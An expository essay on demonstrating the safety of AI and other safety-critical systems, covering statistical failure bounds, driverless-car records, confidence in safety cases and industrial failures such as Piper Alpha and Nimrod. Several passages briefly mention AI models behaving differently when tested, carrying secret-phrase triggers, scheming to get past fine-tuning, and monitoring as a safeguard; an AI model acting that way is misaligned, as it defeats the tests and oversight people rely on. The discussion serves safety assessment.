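A failure rate of one in a million is not very low for a popular AI system. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day (an invented figure) would have about 100 failures daily. For a catastrophe that the whole deployment might cause, the natural trial is a year of operation. The example safety case by Buhl and colleagues sets its limit at one chance in ten million per year. A record with no catastrophes could support that claim by itself only after about 30 million years.

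The bound also assumes that the trials represent real use, that $p$ stays constant, and that the tester notices every failure.

### A long clean record and an equally long future

Aviation software faced this limit decades before AI did. Civil aircraft were required to have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. This requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it could still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show before an aircraft entered service that its software met the requirement.

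They considered an assessor who starts out with no opinion, treating every failure rate as equally plausible. If the software then runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for a further $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running another million.

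This is consistent with the 3/n bound, since the same calculation produces both results. The assessor is 95 percent sure that the failure rate is below $3/t_0$. A rate of $1/t_0$ is well within that limit, and software with that rate would probably fail during the next $t_0$ hours.

An assessor who starts with a favourable opinion of the software can reach a stronger conclusion, but mostly because of that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini looked for starting beliefs that would let someone conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that the software had an even chance of running for a million hours without one. One set of beliefs that met this condition already put the chance at 46 percent before any testing.

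A developer's good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that a new one will succeed. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ of its past uses, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve, even if the new product resembles the old ones.

Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long a tester would have to wait to see a failure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For software with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait is about $10^{10}$ hours, or over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces that to 114 years. Running copies in parallel would not shorten the wait for a catastrophe that depends on the whole deployment, such as one caused by many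 copies of an AI model acting together, because there is only one deployment to observe.

Engineers can simulate far more operation than they could in 1993 because computers are much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their 1993 paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that relying on more simulation shifts the doubt to the simulator and to whatever decides if each answer was correct. They also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that later writers had attributed to them. How much anyone can claim depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

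### Driverless cars and evidence from before the road test

Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their fatality rate was no higher. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to support the same claim about the injury rate.

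These calculations ignore anything engineers know about the car before it goes on the road. *Conservative Bayesian inference* adds that knowledge without overstating it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which is more than any assessor can justify. The conservative version needs only a limited claim, such as 90 percent confidence that the car meets its engineering target. Many sets of probabilities fit that claim, and the method uses whichever gives the least reassuring answer.

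In the example given by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the engineering target $\epsilon$ is a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The claim is only that the car is as safe as a human driver, whose rate is $p$. If the assessor's confidence in the target is $\theta$, the least reassuring assumption after a clean record is that the car's rate is either exactly $\epsilon$ or just above $p$, where an unsafe car has the best chance of getting through the test. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence in the claim after $n$ miles without a death:

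$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Setting this to 95 percent and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

The answer depends heavily on $\theta$:

| Confidence in the target before road testing | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10 and 90 percent, and the other two follow from the formula. An assessor who starts at 50 percent needs almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. An assessor who starts at 95 percent needs no road test, because they already have the required confidence in the claim. The method can save a great deal of testing, but the assessor must justify $\theta$ by other means.

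Zhao and colleagues suggest basing $\theta$ on the parts of the car that do not use machine learning. A simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop is small enough for engineers to check by conventional methods. The assessor can then ask what fraction of similar systems, after similar checks, proved free of dangerous faults over long use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes this kind of inference in a safety case template, so the assessor can present the argument for $\theta$ as a claim that reviewers can challenge.

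AI developers would struggle to supply a comparable figure, because their models are opaque and soon replaced. Monitoring software around the model might serve as the simple backup, but only for harms it can detect and stop in time.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes causing any injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That amounts to roughly 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. The human figure includes an upward adjustment for crashes not reported to the police, but the reduction would still be about 74 percent without it.

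The company calculated these figures itself, though from crash reports that federal rules require it to file. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The evidence on serious injuries is also strong, despite the small numbers. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true average for that distance were nine such crashes, its rate would be less than a sixth of the human rate.

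The record provides much less evidence about deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over the same distance, so even with no deaths, the record would fall just short of the required 275 million miles. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not test the claim about deaths separately.

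On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) reports that the department called the repeated entries into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them but kept its cars on city streets, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

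The ban is compatible with the good injury record. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, and a car that drives into a closed lane adds to an injury count only if somebody gets hurt. An average over all miles mostly reflects the most common situations. The relevant $n$ for construction closures is the number of closures the cars have encountered. If a fleet had encountered 300 and handled them all correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate at closures would be 1 in 100, whether it had driven a million miles or a billion. The record provides no bound for situations the fleet has never encountered.

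The improvement also varies between familiar situations. Waymo reports 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. A fleet that moved to roads with a different mix of hazards would have a different average improvement, even if the cars drove exactly as before.

The department had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the company had taken corrective steps. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a repair can fail or introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in it seems to be to run the repaired system for a long time. Simulations of work zones could provide some of that operating experience if they are realistic enough.

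### Why AI models break the assumptions

When three cars enter the same closure, their errors are not independent, because the cars run the same software and face the same confusing scene. Copies of a language model have the same problem. Suppose a developer runs three million tests by writing 1,000 scenarios and generating 3,000 variations of each. If the model either handles every variation of a scenario or fails them all, the developer has only 1,000 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 in 1,000 instead of one in a million.

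*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the assumption that test runs are independent. Its model lets the probability of failure depend on whether the previous run failed, and includes the assessor's confidence that the runs are related. This makes the assumption explicit, but the assessor still needs evidence about how related the tests are. A record without failures provides little, because failures that come in clusters do not show up until the first cluster occurs.

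Tests also have to resemble real use, with each kind of input appearing about as often as it will in operation. A developer can approximate this by sampling past conversations, but people will find new uses for the model, and they may give it longer tasks and access to more tools. Attackers make the problem worse because they choose their inputs. A phrase that defeats the safeguards might turn up once in a billion ordinary prompts, but once somebody posts it online, it might turn up in thousands of prompts an hour. Models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

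How much an old version's record counts toward a new version depends on how confident the assessor is that the new one is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues calculated the effect for a car whose earlier version had completed the 69 million miles in their example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no more miles. At 99 percent confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80 percent about 170 million, more than the original version needed. The last figure is so high partly because the prior confidence in the engineering target applied only to the old version. AI developers often change a model to make it more capable, which is a reason to doubt that the new version is at least as safe.

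A person or program must also recognise each failure. If an automated grader misses half the failures at random, the bound doubles to $6/n$. If it misses every failure of one kind, such as subtle flaws in code, no number of tests will reveal that kind.

Developers can limit the damage from these gaps by releasing a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for driverless cars that uses conservative Bayesian predictions to decide how far deployment can expand as safe operation accumulates. Staged release suits failures that people can notice and survive. After $n$ uses without a failure, a system whose failure rate is at the 3/n bound would still fail an average of three times in the next $n$ uses, which may be acceptable for minor crashes but not for catastrophes.

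### Extrapolating from tests to rare behaviour

When direct testing would take too long, an analyst can look for a trend in the observed failures and extend it. The oldest such method for software is the *reliability growth model*. Engineers test a program until it fails, fix the fault, and test again. They then fit a curve to the results to predict how reliable the program will be after more fixes.

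Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose failure probability had fallen from 0.98 per input to about 0.0008 as testers removed the first few bugs. The probabilities lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A typical flight control system is required to have a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour flight, or about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ per input, and the extended line reached that level after 23 bugs. But at normal operating speed, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

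Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

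Milder events provide more data than serious failures. Developers of driverless cars, for example, can plot how often a human has to take over and extrapolate the trend. Zhao and colleagues consider this extrapolation useful for planning but not for deciding whether a car is safe. Takeovers could become rarer because the cars moved to easier roads, and the takeovers that disappear first may not be the ones that prevent deaths.

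Another shortcut is to multiply the failure rates of two safeguards, such as a model and a separate monitor. As with the reactor's generators, this works only if they fail independently, and Butler and Finelli show how hard that is to test. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in $10^{10}$ hours. If they actually fail together once in $10^7$ hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the tester might accept an estimate that was too low by a factor of 1,000. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Such experiments can show that fairly unreliable programs do not fail independently, but they cannot confirm independence when joint failures are too rare to observe.

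Language models allow a more informative kind of extrapolation, because a tester can sometimes measure the chance of a bad answer without waiting for the model to give one. The tester can calculate the chance of a particular wording of that answer by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token. The tester does this for many prompts and extrapolates from how the highest chance found grows with the number of prompts.

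As an invented example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the bad answer, the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the worst in 10,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Running each of the 10,000 prompts once would almost certainly produce no failures, and the 3/n bound would then allow up to 3,000 failures in ten million uses. If the trend continues, the worst prompt in ten million will produce the bad answer nearly every time, and there will be about 17 failures in total. The forecast is much more precise than the bound, and it points to a problem that the test would have missed.

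The method gets its precision by assuming that the trend continues and that future prompts resemble the sample. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase may give no sign of it on other prompts, so the measured trend would miss it. The tester also needs a checkable definition of a bad answer, which is easier to write for a forbidden recipe than for sabotage spread over a week of work. A developer can test the method by forecasting from 10,000 prompts to a million and then running the million. Success would justify some trust in forecasts at a similar scale. Butler and Finelli's objection still applies beyond that scale, because a model of failure that is accurate where failures are common enough to count may be wrong where they are rarer.

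## Can confidence in a safety case be given as a probability?

The number of incident-free test miles a driverless car needs depends heavily on how confident the assessor was in its safety beforehand. A safety case is the natural source for that starting confidence, but most do not express it as a number. Their top-level claim is simply that the risk is acceptable, so an executive who reads it still has to ask how confident to be in that claim.

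Barrett and colleagues tried to answer this question for the cyber inability template. They expanded part of it, applied a method called Assurance 2.0, and calculated how confident a reader should be in the result.

### How Assurance 2.0 works

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a stricter way of building and judging safety cases. Reviewers consider a probability only after they have checked the logic and the evidence, searched for reasons to doubt them, and decided whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

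Every step of the argument should be a deduction, or as close to one as possible, with side-claims to supply any missing premises. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that when smaller claims only "strongly suggest" a larger one, either the step is a fallacy or a premise is missing, and the gap can hide a safety flaw.

Logic cannot settle whether the evidence at the bottom of the tree is good enough, so reviewers set a threshold. Once the evidence for a claim passes it, they treat the claim as true in the rest of the argument. It isn't enough for the claim to be probable given the evidence, because reviewers may have believed it before they saw any. They should also ask how much likelier the evidence $e$ is if the claim $c$ is true than if it is false. One measure of this is

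$$\log \frac{P(e \mid c)}{P(e \mid \neg c)}$$

Suppose a developer relies on an automated grader because it marked last year's model correctly. If this year's model makes different mistakes, the grader could have passed last year's check whether or not it can spot the new ones. The two probabilities are then equal and the logarithm is zero, so the evidence does not help show that the grader can spot the new mistakes.

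Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards because engineers should search for both systematically and record what they find. One way to search is to write a *counter-case*, a safety case for the claim that the system is unsafe. When a reviewer raises a defeater, the claim it casts doubt on counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim, including the top-level one. The developer then has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the defeater as a residual doubt. The search can stop when reviewers are confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision.

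Developers are badly placed to find defeaters in their own safety cases because they want the cases to succeed. Barrett and colleagues want the team that wrote a case to challenge it first, then colleagues who did not work on it, then outsiders. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and the prosecution roughly cancel out. Outside reviewers of one missile defence system discovered that it was vulnerable to an accidental launch. Someone involved said this was partly because the reviewers were not strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

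Reviewers can accept a residual doubt only if it poses little risk, and they also have to consider how many such doubts there are. Ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable when a hundred would not. Barrett and colleagues found no procedure in Assurance 2.0 for estimating these risks, and for AI the estimate can become circular. The cyber template relies on monitoring to catch novel attacks because nobody can assess them in advance. If the monitoring is imperfect, the developer has to estimate the risk from the novel attacks it would miss, which are among those nobody can assess.

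Bloomfield and Rushby, who wrote mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls, say that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works. AI developers do not understand their models that well, so some steps that would be deductions for an aircraft are likely to remain judgements for an AI system.

### Fifty simulated experts

To calculate confidence in a whole case, reviewers start with its lowest-level claims. Some are easy to check against test records, such as whether a model scored below a threshold. Others are forecasts, such as whether executives would take a profitable system offline within a day.

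Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 professional roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, received a summary of the others' answers and estimated again. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points.

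They first tried the procedure on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The simulated experts were better *calibrated* than the site's human forecasters, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. This is limited support for the procedure, because if 40 percent of the questions resolved as "yes", a forecaster who answered 40 percent every time would be perfectly calibrated but no help with any particular question. The simulated experts' answers were in fact less extreme than the human forecasters' answers.

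The simulated experts then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters to the cyber template would hold up. Seven of the estimates fell between 62 and 73 percent, including 67 percent for the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a system down and 69 percent for the objection that serious attacks may stay secret. The eighth objection, that a model might scheme to get past fine-tuning, received 19 percent. If the defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them held up would be about one in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the case to remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

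Across ten repetitions, each estimate had a standard deviation of between 4 and 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, so it is easier for outsiders to check than one person's hunch. But copies of one model can all make the same mistake, and nobody knows the true probability for any of these defeaters.

### Why seven components need 99.3 percent each

The calculation itself concerns the seven-day shutdown claim beneath C2.2, which allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for shutdown. Each of these three subclaims has some evidence and a side-claim about that evidence. The seventh component is the side-claim that there are no delays between stages. Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative probabilities:

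| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The *product method* multiplies everything together. With 0.8 for the seventh component, the overall confidence is

$$0.48 \times 0.81 \times 0.56 \times 0.8 \approx 0.17$$

The *sum of doubts* method adds up the doubts instead, where the doubt about a component is one minus the confidence in it. For $n$ components with confidence $p_i$, the overall confidence is at least

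$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so this lower limit is below zero, and Barrett and colleagues round it up to zero.

They then asked how much confidence each component would need for an overall confidence of 95 percent. If all seven components have the same probability $p$, the product method requires $p^7 = 0.95$, and the sum of doubts requires $7(1-p) = 0.05$. Both give a $p$ of about 99.3 percent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be this confident in claims about how people will behave in future.

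A complete safety case would be much larger. With 100 components, each would need about 99.95 percent confidence for an overall confidence of about 95 percent, and 99.3 percent for each would give only about 50 percent overall. The methods also penalise thoroughness, because writing down a hidden assumption adds a component and lowers the overall confidence, even though the argument is no weaker.

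### When components depend on each other

The product method assumes that the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts too, but the lower limit it gives holds however the components are related. If seven components each have 95 percent confidence, the overall figure is at least 65 percent. It is 70 percent if the components are independent, and 95 percent if the same circumstances would make all seven false. Shared causes of failure made the reactor's backup generators less useful, but here they raise overall confidence. The argument needs every component to hold, so it is less likely to fail when the components would all be false together than when each could be false separately.

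Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either method for general use. They found that both nearly always give a very low figure at the top of a large argument and take little account of how it is built. They now choose a rule according to how the subclaims support the larger claim. Their example has three subclaims with confidence of 90, 85 and 80 percent:

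| How the subclaims support the larger claim | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and their relationship is unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional probabilities (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate share of the concerns (50%, 30%, 20%) | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| They cover the same concerns and overlap completely | Highest of the three | 90% |
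| They address the same concerns independently | One minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The doubt is 45 percent under one rule and 0.3 percent under the other, so reviewers need good reasons for the choice. For the seven-day claim, Bloomfield and Rushby decided that each stage builds on the one before. The estimates for the later stages already assumed that the earlier ones had succeeded, so the correct result for the three subclaims is still their product, 21.8 percent, which the seventh component reduces to 17 percent. The low figure therefore comes from the low inputs, not from a mistaken assumption of independence.

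Independent lines of argument can help much more. Two lines that each leave 8.5 percent doubt would together leave about 0.7 percent. With two such lines for each component, the fragment could reach 95 percent confidence overall if each line had about 91.5 percent, whereas a single line per component would need 99.3 percent. But if a tenth of each line's failures came from a shared cause, each of the two lines would need about 95 percent.

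Bloomfield and Rushby's treatment of this uncertainty seems too pessimistic. They combine 95 percent confidence from testing with 90 percent from an automated analysis of the code, which gives 99.5 percent if the two are independent. They then multiply by 90 percent confidence that the two are independent and get 89.5 percent, which is less than testing alone provided. But if the two methods overlapped, testing would still support 95 percent confidence. Averaging over the two possibilities gives about 99 percent.

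### A probability inside the claim

All these figures are probabilities about the argument. A developer can instead put the probability inside the claim, for example by claiming that the chance of losses above a given sum is below some limit. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this where the aim is to establish a probability for the system, as in some nuclear safety cases. The developer then has to justify the number with a theory about that particular system, and can improve the number by changing the design.

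The claim that monitoring detects *all* novel attacks within a day is hard to believe, because some past attacks went unnoticed for weeks. A developer might be able to show that monitoring detects 90 percent of them in time. If revision and shutdown each meet their deadlines in 95 percent of the cases that reach them, the developer takes the AI offline within seven days for about 81 percent of attacks (invented figures). An executive needs to know both this share of attacks and a reviewer's confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind it, which might be only 70 percent.

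### Do the calculations work?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such techniques and found little evidence that any gave trustworthy results. Most proposers had only shown an example with a plausible answer. Experimenters tested one technique with 31 master's students, but they used the same data to set its parameters. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate.

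Graydon and Holloway produced counterexamples for nine of the techniques, mostly by altering the proposers' examples. Some techniques average confidence across subclaims, so the result can be high when 19 subclaims are strong and one is very weak, even if the weak one concerns a lethal hazard. The average also depends on how the writer divides the argument. Subclaims at 95 and 50 percent average 72.5 percent, but splitting the first into ten subclaims, each at 95 percent, raises the average to 90.9 percent. In another technique, confidence that the list of hazards was complete could fall from 99.9 percent to 0.01 percent while confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90 to 86 percent.

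Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0 reviewers would reject the very weak subclaim before anyone calculated a probability. Their method also multiplies by confidence that the hazard list is complete, so confidence in safety in the last example would fall to 0.009 percent. They call the splitting example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole campaign.

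These replies deal with the counterexamples, but Graydon and Holloway's main complaint was the lack of validation. Bloomfield and Rushby offer no experiment or historical study showing that claims rated at 95 percent are true about 95 percent of the time. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

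The figures are easier to defend as a guide to what to work on. Barrett and colleagues estimate that refuting the main defeater to the detection evidence would raise overall confidence from 17 to 25 percent, while refuting the one about shutdown would raise it only to 20 percent. So a team could reasonably work on detection first, even if it trusted none of the three totals.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

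Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), give a general formula for how doubt about an argument adds to the risk it reports. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

Safety documents usually report only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of disaster if their reasoning is right. A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, but $P(X \mid \neg A)$, the probability of disaster if the reasoning is wrong, is the hardest term to estimate because the analysis that might have supplied a figure has failed.

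Their example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva whose safety report argued that it could not cause a catastrophe. They calculate that even if that argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, $P(X \mid \neg A)$ would have to be below 0.15 percent for the risk to be worth taking. Multiplying these two probabilities gives a limit on the total risk of about 1.5 in ten million. They consider it too bold to assume such a low $P(X \mid \neg A)$ without further argument.

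Published calculations of such risks can change. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a team of scientists first calculated that, under one set of assumptions, the chance of a collider catastrophe was below one in 5,000, and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". Their revised paper lowered the limit to one in 50,000. The revision was reassuring, but readers of the first version could not have known from the figure that it would change tenfold.

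The formula applies equally to probabilistic risk assessment, where $A$ means that the analyst's model is right. In the reactor example, treating the generators' failures as independent gave a core damage frequency of one in ten million per year, and allowing for shared causes gave about one in 100,000. An analyst who is 90 percent sure that the failures are independent should report

$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-5} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-6}$$

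which is 11 times the original figure. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Challenger disaster as a real case of misplaced trust in a number. Engineers were seriously worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on risk estimates that took too little account of what nobody knew.

Confidence of 95 percent is therefore far too low for an AI system that could cause a catastrophe, unless something other than the argument limits the danger. If a developer claims a risk of one in ten million per year with that confidence, the total risk stays below twice the claimed figure only if $P(X \mid \neg A)$ is less than about one in 500,000. That is a very strong assumption about a system whose safety argument has failed.

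A second argument could help more than refining the first. If two arguments for the collider each had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. The total risk would then stay within the limit as long as the chance of disaster when both were flawed was below 15 percent. But if a tenth of each argument's flaws were shared, the chance that both were flawed would be about one in 10,000, and the chance of disaster in that case would have to be below 0.15 percent.

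## How have the two methods fared in other industries?

The chance that a safety argument is flawed is hard to estimate from the argument itself, but some industries have used both methods long enough to leave a record. The best-documented cases are mostly failures, because investigators write long reports after disasters, while nobody investigates the accidents that a good safety case or risk assessment prevented.

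### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift started the pump without knowing. The explosions and fires killed 167 people and destroyed the platform. Until then, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991), the authorities had applied one rigid set of rules to every installation and enforced it by inspection.

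Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations in 1990. According to the government's statement in Hansard (1990), the main one was that operators should carry out formal safety assessments of their own installations. The resulting regulations took effect in 1993. After November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation in British waters unless HSE, the regulator, had accepted its safety case.

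The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) provides early evidence on whether this worked. By March 1995, the Executive's assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before their safety cases could be accepted, and 575 more that might prevent acceptance. Some led to physical changes. One operator replaced or agreed to replace six mooring lines on a floating platform. The owner of a drilling rig failed to show that the rig's risks were tolerable, so it withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain.

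HSE also compared risk estimates from 13 safety cases before and after planned safety work. The operators predicted that the work, if finished, would reduce expected deaths across the 13 installations from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70 percent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction, and their owners were already modifying them heavily, partly for commercial reasons. HSE thought it unlikely that the regulations alone explained the improvement.

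Surveys support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the rest credited Cullen's report. Of 1,102 offshore workers, 72 percent said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident about the control of risks. But nearly a quarter of the workers thought a safety case was a list of improvements that HSE had ordered. The industry had committed between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion to complying with the regulations.

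It would take a long time to tell from accident statistics whether safety cases prevent disasters, because a few disasters dominate the statistics. Suppose that without safety cases, a disaster like Piper Alpha would have happened every 30 years on average (an invented figure). Even if safety cases had no effect, there would be about a 50% chance of going 20 years without such a disaster.

### The Nimrod safety case

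On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The physical cause was a hot duct close to fuel. The duct carried air from one engine to start another, and its designers ran it through the bottom of a bay where leaking fuel could collect, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management*. The manufacturer added more hot ducting in about 1979 and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989, which made fuel more likely to escape. The bay had no fire suppression system.

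A safety case should have caught this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out its first two phases between 2001 and 2004, and a Ministry of Defence project team completed the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

BAE had listed the hazard as number H73. The review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and that H73 was both. BAE's staff told the customer that the work was complete and deliberately withheld how much remained. The project team later classified H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that Baber, who led that team, afterwards said it had graded an explosion in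 the bay as "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

So the analysts had recorded the danger but failed to work out how serious it was. Assurance 2.0 has a rule that an unresolved doubt leaves every claim above it unsupported. Under that rule, the open hazards would have blocked the conclusion that the aircraft was safe. But the rule works only if someone reads the case. The project team had given the job to a fairly junior person and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without reading any of the reports.

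Haddon-Cave found that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence of safety. Thirty years without such a fire would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate across the fleet was no more than about one fire every ten years. Even that assumes the aircraft stayed the same, but the Nimrod was ageing, had acquired new refuelling equipment, and had been flying more demanding missions since the late 1990s. According to the chapter of the review reproduced in UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, nobody was tracking the trend in fuel leaks either. A duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared.

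The people who knew the Nimrod best had no part in preparing its safety case. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that very few of the staff at the aircraft's home base even knew the safety case existed. He thought military safety cases had problems well beyond this one aircraft. They were often made long to justify the consultants' invoices, and he had seen GSN diagrams that were yards long. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and they set out to argue that the equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors checked whether the right process had been followed but seldom asked whether the argument was sound.

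Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999, about a decade after he recommended safety cases for oil platforms. He heard that railway companies treated theirs as paperwork, and one senior inspector told him that using outside consultants to write them was "completely ineffective".

Haddon-Cave nonetheless wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable. He recommended making them shorter and writing them in-house with help from operators and maintainers. He also recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, according to Feakins and colleagues.

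The Nimrod failure was partly due to people applying the method badly, since a competent team would probably have dealt with H73. But the method depends on diligent authors and sceptical reviewers, and three organisations failed to supply them for Nimrod. Anyone relying on a safety case needs to know how often that happens, and one notorious example isn't enough to estimate the rate.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

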